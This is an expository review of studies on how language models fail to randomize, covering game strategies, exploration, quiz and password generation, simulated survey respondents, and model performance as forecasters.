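A model can go wrong by failing to identify that the task requires randomness, by choosing the wrong probabilities, or by choosing the right ones but not following them when it picks its moves. Its moves alone rarely show which error it made, so in the most useful experiments, researchers do part of the task for the model.

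### A guard with habits

Gu and colleagues left only the last step to three Gemini models. The prompt described a security agent that must inspect one of four servers, A to D, and told it to select each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit it. Each model made this choice in 1,024 separate calls. An attacker who has watched the agent will attack the server it inspects least, and succeeds unless the agent happens to inspect that server:

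attacker's success rate = 1 − share of inspections at the least-inspected server.

If the guard inspects the four servers equally often, this is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The guard can't do better, because at least one server must get a quarter of the inspections or less.

Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70% of calls, B in 30%, and A and D almost never, so an attacker who knew this pattern would succeed 99.9% of the time. The success rate was also 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash. Against a fair guard, it would be 75%. Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the inspections and did not simulate an attacker who had to learn the pattern. But an attacker could learn it quickly, since a fair guard would skip a given server 20 times in a row only 0.3% of the time.

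When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write multiple-choice questions, the models also tended to put the correct answer under C, so the habit may have little to do with servers.

### Carrying out a stated split

The problem is clearer when the probabilities are uneven. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. Every model nearly always answered "0" when the probability of "1" was below 50% and "1" when it was above. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 calls, and raising the temperature to its maximum had essentially no effect. Gemini strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" when the split was even, but never chose "sun" when the prompt listed it first and gave it 49%.

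Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* ran the same kind of test on six newer models, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When they reasoned before answering, four of the models chose the likelier option whenever the split was uneven. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely option in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 46 of 3,840, while correct randomization would have produced about 166 and about 666, respectively. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8 27B's average error from 9.1 percentage points, when it answered immediately, to 18.4.

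When people repeatedly guess which of two events will happen next, many mistakenly choose the likelier one only about as often as it happens, instead of every time. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. The models made the opposite mistake by always choosing the likelier option when instructed to match. However, the human evidence comes from guessing games, and Foster did not ask people to carry out a stated split.

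Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row while it could see its earlier choices. For an even split, five of the six models now came close to 50%, but by switching options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about 60% for people. Gemma 4 31B chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its runs, while a fair coin would do so in about 12. When the named option had a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 runs and Qwen did so in 41, while independent draws would produce that count in about 12. The other four models still chose the likelier option nearly every time in uneven splits.

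Yang and Zhang found the same compensation within a single reply. When they asked for two answers, each with a 49% chance of being 1, the first was almost always 0 and the second almost always 1. The average is close to the requested 49%, but anyone who has seen the first answer can predict the second.

Failing to randomize can cause errors even when there is no opponent, as in one of Yang and Zhang's problems. A biologist measures how active two similar genes are by counting short fragments of RNA. So far, 1,000 fragments have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and the model must assign a further fragment that matches both equally well. To keep the totals accurate, it should choose A 40% of the time. All five models tested worked this out but then almost always chose B. If a model assigned 500 such fragments to B, A's share of the total would fall from 40% to 33%.

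### When one's own prize should not matter

In these tests the model knew the right probabilities or could read them off. In a game it has to work them out from the other player's incentives, which is where people go wrong too. Foster used *asymmetric matching pennies*, a game from a 2001 study by the economists Goeree and Holt. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. In the most lopsided version, with a base prize of $10, the prizes are:

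| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

The $80 makes Top look attractive, but in equilibrium Row still plays it exactly half the time. Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then expects

- 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p dollars from Left, and
- 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p dollars from Right.

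If these differ, Column will always choose the better one, and Row can take advantage of that. They are equal only when p = 1/2. Row's $80 appears in neither formula, so raising it changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 10 + 70q from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/8. Column rarely plays Left because it risks giving Row the $80. If Row plays Top every time, Column can always answer with Right, and Row earns $10 a game instead of the $18.75 it would average in equilibrium.

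In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of people playing Row chose Top. With reasoning, all six models Foster tested chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. The prompt described the prizes but did not mention randomizing.

This is one of the closest numerical matches between models and people in this field, but it's weak evidence of a shared intuition. Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned Goeree or Holt by name in 27% of its replies as Row in this version, so it sometimes recognised the experiment. The models could also apply more theory than most people can. Of the 68 replies Foster read in full, all 28 from Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly, then gave reasons for choosing a single action. One Gemma reply said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but chose one action "since I have to pick one".

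That reasoning makes some sense in a game played once. If Column plays the equilibrium, Top and Bottom earn Row the same on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 played Left in 17% of its replies as Column, slightly more than the equilibrium rate of one in eight, and against that opponent Top earns more. But Gemini never played Left as Column, reasoning that Row would go for the big prize, and as Row it went for the big prize anyway. If Gemini played against a copy of itself, Row would usually get $10.

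Opponents can learn how a model plays and exploit it. A company that negotiates or sets prices through a popular model effectively plays the same game many times, because an opponent can practise on other copies. To estimate how much such an opponent could gain, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find the best counter-move, then tested it on the other half. The opponent earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model.

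Averages can hide this predictability. When Row's two matching prizes were equal, every model chose Top about half the time, as it should. But Gemma chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models nearly always did the same. Their choices averaged about half only because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts.

### Offering a random number generator

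Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. When given explicit probabilities, they used it in practically every decision. Their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. The models could therefore turn a random number into a choice, but had lacked a source of random numbers.

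The tool helped less in the game. The table's first three columns cover Row's decisions in the version with the largest prize. The last two give the opponent's estimated gain over the equilibrium payoff, averaged across both roles and all versions.

| Model | Used the tool | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
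| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 97% | 53% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 100% | 99% | 24% | 11% |

For Haiku and Luna, the remaining gains could be zero. Gemma hardly used the tool here, although it used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric. It seems to use randomness to break ties, not to avoid being predictable, so it stops using the tool as soon as one action looks better.

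Nemotron, by contrast, most likely chose the wrong probabilities. As Column in the same version, it drew a number in 94% of its decisions but played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. It could follow probabilities accurately, since it was off by only 1 point on average when given them and the same tool.

### Seeing that randomness is needed

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) supplied the random choices, so that the experiment tested only the decision to randomize. The game is based on a Chinese story in which the general Tian Ji wins a horse race by cleverly choosing which horse to run against which. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and uses each once. In every round, both players pick a horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins a point. If the opponent picks at random, each of a player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's,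 whatever order the player chooses, so no plan does better than any other. Picking at random is therefore an equilibrium strategy, even though the story suggests that a clever plan should win.

Before each move, the program suggested a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, the two weaker models, mostly followed fixed plans, such as running the fastest horse early, even when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium. The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the random suggestions much more often when they had this hint and played one another. Against weaker opponents they went back to choosing deliberately and won, which is sensible, because an equilibrium strategy gives up the chance to exploit a predictable player. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt. Yang's measure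 counts only the use of the suggested horse, so a model that ignored the suggestion and randomized in some other way would look deterministic.

A problem's wording can also hide the need for randomness. Yang and Zhang described a start-up that must choose between a luxury and an affordable product, while a large competitor tries to match its choice and drive it out. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees an average of $6 million, because 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 both equal 6.

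When Yang and Zhang framed a similar game as matching pennies, the models worked out the right mix but didn't follow it. They were much less likely to consider a mix when given the business story. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the competitor would expect it to go for the $15 million and block that choice, so luxury was safe. A competitor who thought one step further would also choose luxury and leave the start-up with nothing.

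### Playing the same opponent repeatedly

In repeated games, a model can balance its choices against its earlier ones, so its play can look more random than it is. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against each other, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters used both actions almost equally often, but they did so by alternating. If both players alternate in step, the same player wins every round. This happened in some games run without sampling randomness, even though the players' overall frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly.

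*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people in a version of rock-paper-scissors where beating scissors with rock is worth more than other wins. The equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. People often repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. The next move depended detectably on the last result in 36 of 90 people (40%) and 63 of 126 model runs (50%). These proportions are similar, but Zheng and colleagues found that the models followed such rules more rigidly.

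The difference was larger against simple bots. One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. People finished an average of 2.0 wins ahead of it, and the models 4.5 ahead. The other bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, but the models finished 6.4 wins behind. Unlike the program in West and Potts's games, these bots couldn't adapt. The equilibrium mix would have broken even on points against either bot, so the models did worse by trying to outguess the second bot than they would have by playing randomly.

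### Trying uncertain options

Researchers study exploration with *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among several options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Trying a new arm brings information, and returning to the best one so far brings a more reliable reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, described players' choices with formulas such as

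P(arm k) ∝ exp(β × [Q(k) + φ × S(k)]),

where Q is the player's estimate of the arm's average reward and S is how uncertain that estimate is. A low β means that the player often departs at random from the arm that looks best. A positive φ means that the player seeks out arms it knows little about. People do both. But exploration doesn't have to be random. A standard algorithm called UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and always picks the highest total.

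Zhang and colleagues fitted such formulas to people and to models including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning made the models' choices less random and more responsive to uncertainty when there were two arms with fixed average rewards, bringing them to about the human level or past it. Reasoning helped less when there were four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. The models still didn't explore uncertain arms effectively, and people lost the least reward.

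In other experiments, some models settled on one option almost immediately. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times in each of 200 runs, without reasoning. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, people visited each about equally. The models' choices were also fairly even when averaged across runs, but at the lowest temperature they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. Higher temperatures weakened this pattern only somewhat.

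The models lost nothing by sticking to one planet there, since the two were equally good. They also lost little when X yielded gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. At their best settings, they found gold in about 73 or 74 of 100 trials, when the highest possible average was 75. This version was unusually easy for them, because they nearly always tried X first and X was the better planet.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents handed tasks to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and kept using it, and in many runs they had chosen the worse one.

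The names of the arms can produce the same result. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. Each model's score was the reward it missed, scaled from 0 if it always chose the best arm to 1 if it always chose the worst. With meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, the same as UCB. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's score rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 1.00 in one story because it chose the worst arm every time. Gemini was much less affected by these labels, scoring 0.17 to 0.27.

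The models also explored more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the arms were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against the scale they expect, so a positive reward looks good enough for them to stop searching. Each condition had only ten runs, so the scores are rough estimates.

Gu and colleagues propose that poor sampling may be one reason agents explore too little or fail to act on their own conclusions. Poor sampling can't be the main reason in Austin's task, where a fixed rule works well. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence against this explanation in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, then names the biased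 one. The best policy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be biased, which requires no randomness except perhaps to break ties.

An ideal player wins 67.8% of these games. People won about 61%, and so did the best models. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points on average, and several models then matched or outperformed people at that step. It reduced their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points, and every model remained worse than people at choosing buttons.

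## Can models stand in for random procedures and survey samples?

A player who can't randomize loses games, and eventually someone notices. The same failure is easier to miss when a model shuffles quiz answers, divides patients into groups or answers a survey as a member of the public, because each result looks reasonable on its own.

### Quiz answers

Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions in separate calls. The prompt told the models to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D, but none came close. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer under C in 54.6% of its questions and under A in only 4.5%. GPT-4o put it under B in 46.8% and under D in only 5.5%. A student who always chose C would score about 55% on GPT-OSS-120B's questions, compared with 25% if the answers were evenly distributed.

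Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models also favoured C, but the prompt they describe requested only a question, four options and the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues' result is more worrying because they did ask for an even distribution of correct answers, though awkwardly. Each call produced only one question, so the model had to infer that it should pick the correct answer's position at random. Neither study collected quizzes written by people, so we can't tell whether people also favour the middle options.

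### Made-up people

Developers also use language models to write descriptions for image generators. Zhao and colleagues asked each of the same six models for 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat. Gender and ethnicity had to match US census figures, heights had to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and seven coat colours had to be equally common. The table shows some of the results.

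| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Green coats | 14.3% | 54% | 28% | 28% | 96% | 55% | 29% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm | 3.9 cm |

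The models missed the gender target in both directions, so one shared stereotype can't explain the results. Qwen3 came closest to the ethnicity target, with a total-variation distance of 0.07, but 1,000 random draws from the target distribution would typically come within about 0.02. Heights hardly varied. Nearly everyone Llama 3.3 described was within 2 cm of its 172.5 cm average.

Every model made at least 28% of the coats green, twice the target, and at most 8% black. Black is presumably one of the most common colours for real coats, so the models don't seem to have copied the clothes people usually write about. They may have picked green because it looks spontaneous, as people seem to do with the number 7, but that is a guess.

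When Zhao and colleagues tested five models on one characteristic at a time, only one of the 20 results passed their statistical test (DeepSeek on gender), so having to meet four requirements at once was not the main problem.

### Assigning patients

When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models to assign 20 patients to treatment or control at random, a small version of Llama 3.1 switched groups 80% of the time. This keeps the groups about the same size, so the totals would look normal. But anyone who knows the last assignment can guess the next one correctly four times out of five.

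Trials randomize partly so that nobody can steer particular patients into a particular group. Suppose half of the eligible patients are robust and recover 70% of the time, the other half are frail and recover 30% of the time, and the treatment does nothing. A doctor who wants the treatment to succeed enrols a robust patient whenever they expect the next place to be in the treatment group, and a frail one otherwise. If the doctor guesses correctly with probability q, robust patients make up a share q of the treatment group and 1 − q of the control group. The difference between the two recovery rates is then

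[0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)] − [0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q] = 0.4 × (2q − 1).

With a fair coin, q is 0.5 and the difference is zero. With Llama 3.1's assignments, q is 0.8, and the useless treatment seems to raise the recovery rate from 38% to 62%, a false benefit of 24 percentage points. If a person made up the assignments, making the same error but alternating only 60% of the time, the false benefit would be 8 points, a third as large.

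The example is extreme because it assumes a doctor who steers every patient and knows all the earlier assignments, which a well-blinded trial would hide. Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured only the sequences, not an actual trial. Asking the model about each patient in a separate call would remove the alternation, but a model that strongly favours one group could then put nearly everyone in it.

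### Passwords

*Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the security company Irregular, gave several models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each, always in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 returned only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. An attacker who tried that one first would succeed about 36% of the time. Irregular had set the temperature to 0.7. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, the same password still came up twice in ten requests.

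None of Claude's 50 passwords contained the same character twice. Only about a quarter of random 16-character strings drawn from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard have no repeats, so 50 in a row would essentially never happen by chance. People also avoid repeats when they make up digits, as do post-trained models when they list numbers.

In other ways, the passwords that chat models gave look unlike human ones. They were jumbles of letters, digits and symbols that few people would invent, and each model had its own patterns. In the lists Irregular printed, 44 of GPT-5.2's 50 first suggestions began with a lower-case v, and 41 of Gemini 3 Flash's 50 passwords began with K or k. But the technology site TechSpot suggests that AI has inherited weaknesses similar to those of people, who reuse patterns and make predictable swaps, such as "3" for "E". This fits one of Irregular's examples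 well, in which a coding agent setting up a database wrote the password P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024.

Programs that rate password strength miss the problem because they examine one password at a time. They express strength in *bits*, where b bits means roughly 2^b equally likely possibilities, and several rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits. VPN Central's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws* reports that Irregular estimated 27 bits for Claude, compared with 98 for a truly random password. At 27 bits, there are about 134 million possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. Even the 27-bit estimate overstates the protection for anyone who receives the most common password.

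Coding agents can run a proper password generator, but they don't always do so. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but made up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also write made-up passwords into configuration files while working on other tasks, so the user may never know the passwords exist.

### Simulating a survey

Some researchers replace survey respondents with a model that plays many people, a method called *silicon sampling*. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions with five-point answer scales from the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys. They described 100 personas by race, sex, age, education, income and party, using combinations of these traits from one of Pew's surveys, and had GPT-4o answer every question once as each persona. The average total-variation distance from the real survey results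 was 0.46, which means nearly half of the model's answers would have to change to match them. The answers of 100 randomly chosen members of the public would be off by 0.08 or less on average.

Much of the error seems to come from answers that don't vary. Jang and colleagues paired 20 of the questions with five personas and asked each of the 100 pairs 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the pairs. For 80%, it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

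A real person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat their answer, so consistency is not always a fault. But six characteristics describe a group of people, who disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of one half of the population and 55% of the other half support a policy, so overall support is 57.5%. A model that always gives each group's majority answer will report 100% support.

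Choosing the personas more carefully did not help. Jang and colleagues drew a new set for each question from the people who had answered it, and the distance was 0.48. They then dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o, in a single call per question, what percentage of the public would choose each answer. This cut the distance to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these direct estimates were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

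A distance of 0.22 is still large, and researchers can measure it only where a real survey exists. For an unsurveyed population, they would have to trust the description.

### Varying the prompt

A description is not enough for researchers who need an answer from each simulated person, for example because the personas will later talk to one another. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the personas but varied the prompt. For each call, their program picked one of four orders for the answer options, one of three ways of asking the question and one of three arrangements of the persona text, for 36 combinations in all. The average distance fell by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without extra calls.

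The method relies on a weakness of GPT-4o, whose answer often depends on details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. If one order leads it to "agree" and another to "disagree", mixing the orders produces both answers. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt had almost no effect.

Almost any variation brings such concentrated answers closer to a real survey, so some improvement was to be expected. Suppose the public's answers to a question split 30/30/20/10/10. A model that always picks the first option is 0.70 away from this split, but a model that ignores the question and spreads its answers evenly is 0.20 away. A shorter distance is therefore weak evidence that the added variation reflects real differences of opinion.

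For better evidence, Jang and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican personas. Meaningless variation should blur the differences between the parties, but the gap between them had the same direction as in Pew's data on 76% of questions, up from 64% with the fixed prompt. The variation therefore seems to carry some information, although the model still missed the direction on about a quarter of the questions.

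### Simulating human mistakes

A simulated participant in a psychology experiment should hold plausible opinions and also make the mistakes that people make. A group of simulated participants should make those mistakes about as often as people do, with similar differences between individuals.

Zhang and Ma (2026) made this comparison in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, using data from 2,058 Americans who had taken 16 classic tests of judgement and answered many other questions. Six models each received a written profile based on a person's answers and took the tests in that person's place. The prompts did not ask for written reasoning. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects found in the human participants, Gemma 4 31B reproduced five, and the other four models reproduced six or seven.

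All six models reproduced the conjunction effect in the Linda problem. In this version, different participants judged the two statements, so nobody could compare them directly. One of the six, gpt-oss-120b, also overrated combinations in Jhang's tests, which similarly separated the statements by having the model judge each in its own call. Zhang and Ma suggest that this error persists because the description of Linda makes the feminist detail seem typical, and models learn such associations from text.

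On most of the other probability tests, the simulated participants were too rational. In the test of probability matching, all six models chose the best strategy, always guessing the more likely event, but only 30% of people did. In the problem about engineers and lawyers, three models often answered with the stated proportion, 30% or 70%, and ignored the personality sketch, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced *denominator neglect*, in which people prefer a draw with more winning tickets even when the chance of winning is lower.

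A model can also fail to simulate people because its answers are too accurate. In a test of whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates of how many countries are in Africa, Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, whereas most people would have to guess.

The models were also poor at predicting which people would make a given mistake. The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts was mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tests it was no better than chance. The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones and were less extreme. A simulated group can therefore show the Linda effect without identifying which people are prone to it.

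Van Koevering and Kleinberg warn that simulated participants may mislead researchers by exaggerating human biases, but Zhang and Ma mostly found the opposite. Both can be right because they studied different abilities. In the first study, models alternated between heads and tails more than people do, while in the second, they made fewer reasoning errors than people do on judgement tests. GPT-5 also made too few conjunction errors when it simulated American voters for Imannezhad and colleagues. A researcher who replaced people with models would overestimate human error in coin-flip experiments and underestimate it in judgement tests, so no single correction would work for both.

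Of the three DeepSeek models in Zhang and Ma's study, V4-Flash reproduced 11 effects and its two predecessors reproduced seven each. This doesn't fit the pattern one might expect, in which simulations get worse as models get better at probability. The study can't show why V4-Flash did better, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

Zhang and Ma also tried to correct simulated answers afterwards, though only on a personality questionnaire. They compared real and simulated answers for 10% to 50% of the participants, then used the differences to adjust the simulated answers for everyone else. Adjusting each question separately removed most of the error in average scores but hardly improved the predictions of individual answers. The method also requires recruiting some of the people the simulation was supposed to replace.

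## What do these errors do to models used as forecasters and judges?

A model that stands in for experimental participants should reproduce human errors, but one that forecasts events or grades answers should avoid them. Some errors in forecasting and grading resemble human misconceptions of chance, such as neglecting a base rate. Others are unrelated to those misconceptions, as when a judge prefers whichever answer comes second.

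### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a company an 80% chance of releasing a product by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company releases it by then and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

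The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores on average

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Exaggerating to 90% raises this to 0.17, and hedging at 60% raises it to 0.20.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they give. Checking this takes more than one forecast, and calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely than others. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". Someone who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question. Their Brier score would have been 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22.

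A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a base-rate forecast. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5, against a typical 0.15 to 0.20 for the best human forecasters. But the human scores come from different questions, which may have been easier.

### Models against the best people

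Metaculus has compared forecasting bots with its professional forecasters on the same questions since 2024. The bots are programs that search for news and then ask one or more language models for a probability. The human team has ten professionals, and the bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

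Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 49% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 60%. They would score −0.3 if they gave it 59.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

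Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, support the same conclusion. The benchmark compares models with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

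Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute also lists the age of these forecasts as a weakness. Comparing forecasts of different questions requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

Another problem is that half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the market's price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None demonstrably did better after a correction for the number of tests. On ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying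 the price would have scored 70.9.

The superforecasters saw prices too, so the comparison is fair to them in that respect, but it shows less about independent judgement than the headline suggests. The Metaculus result is better evidence of independent judgement because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human teams.

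### Which errors survive in forecasts?

Base-rate neglect doesn't seem to limit these systems as forecasters. In July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of questions about economic and other data series. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks looking up base rates gives models an advantage on these questions. Metaculus also helps its own bots by prompting them to describe what will happen if nothing changes and reminding them that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight.

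The models in *OptimismBench* made no errors at all when a scenario stated the base rate. If the prompt gave a university's acceptance rate as 25%, they answered 25%. Their answers became less consistent in 60 everyday scenarios with no stated rate, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop planning to sell online. Each of 16 models estimated the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The benchmark combines the two into a score called *Skew*:

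Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

The benchmark treats a positive Skew as optimism. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, from Gemini 3.1 Pro at +4.2 to GLM-4.7-flash at +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

These labels are misleading, because the formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100. It measures whether the two estimates add up to more than 100%, and swapping them doesn't change the result. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 45% has a Skew of +15, and so does a model that reverses those numbers. A very optimistic model that always puts success at 95% and failure at 5% has a Skew of zero.

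GPT-5.4-mini had a Skew of +13.1, but its estimates averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure. This looks more like a tendency to rate whatever the question mentions as likely than like optimism.

The error is still worth correcting because it makes a forecast depend on whether the question asks about success or failure. Asking both ways and averaging the answers helps. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing, which implies an 80% chance of passing. The average, 76%, doesn't depend on which question came first, but it would still be too high if the model were optimistic in the ordinary sense.

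This error also differs from the pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths found in older models, because that pull would leave the two estimates adding up to 100%. *OptimismBench* has no human answers to the same scenarios, so it can't show whether people make this error to a similar degree. But the error doesn't seem to follow the tone of human writing. Some languages use more positive words than others, yet a model's Skew typically varied by only 1.5 points across six languages, compared with 7.2 points between models.

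Post-training clearly affects the score, though not in a consistent direction. The benchmark compares 11 base models with their post-trained versions, including these five:

| Model | Base Skew | Post-trained Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |

Post-training lowered the estimates in all five Qwen pairs and raised them in all four Llama pairs. Some base models, including Llama 3.1 70B, often failed to give a usable answer, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. But if post-training can move the same kind of estimate by 15 points in either direction, a common human bias in the pretraining text is unlikely to be the main cause.

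The five models that made few conjunction errors on this benchmark did much worse when a scenario came in several versions with steadily stronger evidence. Their estimates should consistently rise or fall as the evidence gets stronger, but the models put 28% to 33% of English pairs in the wrong order.

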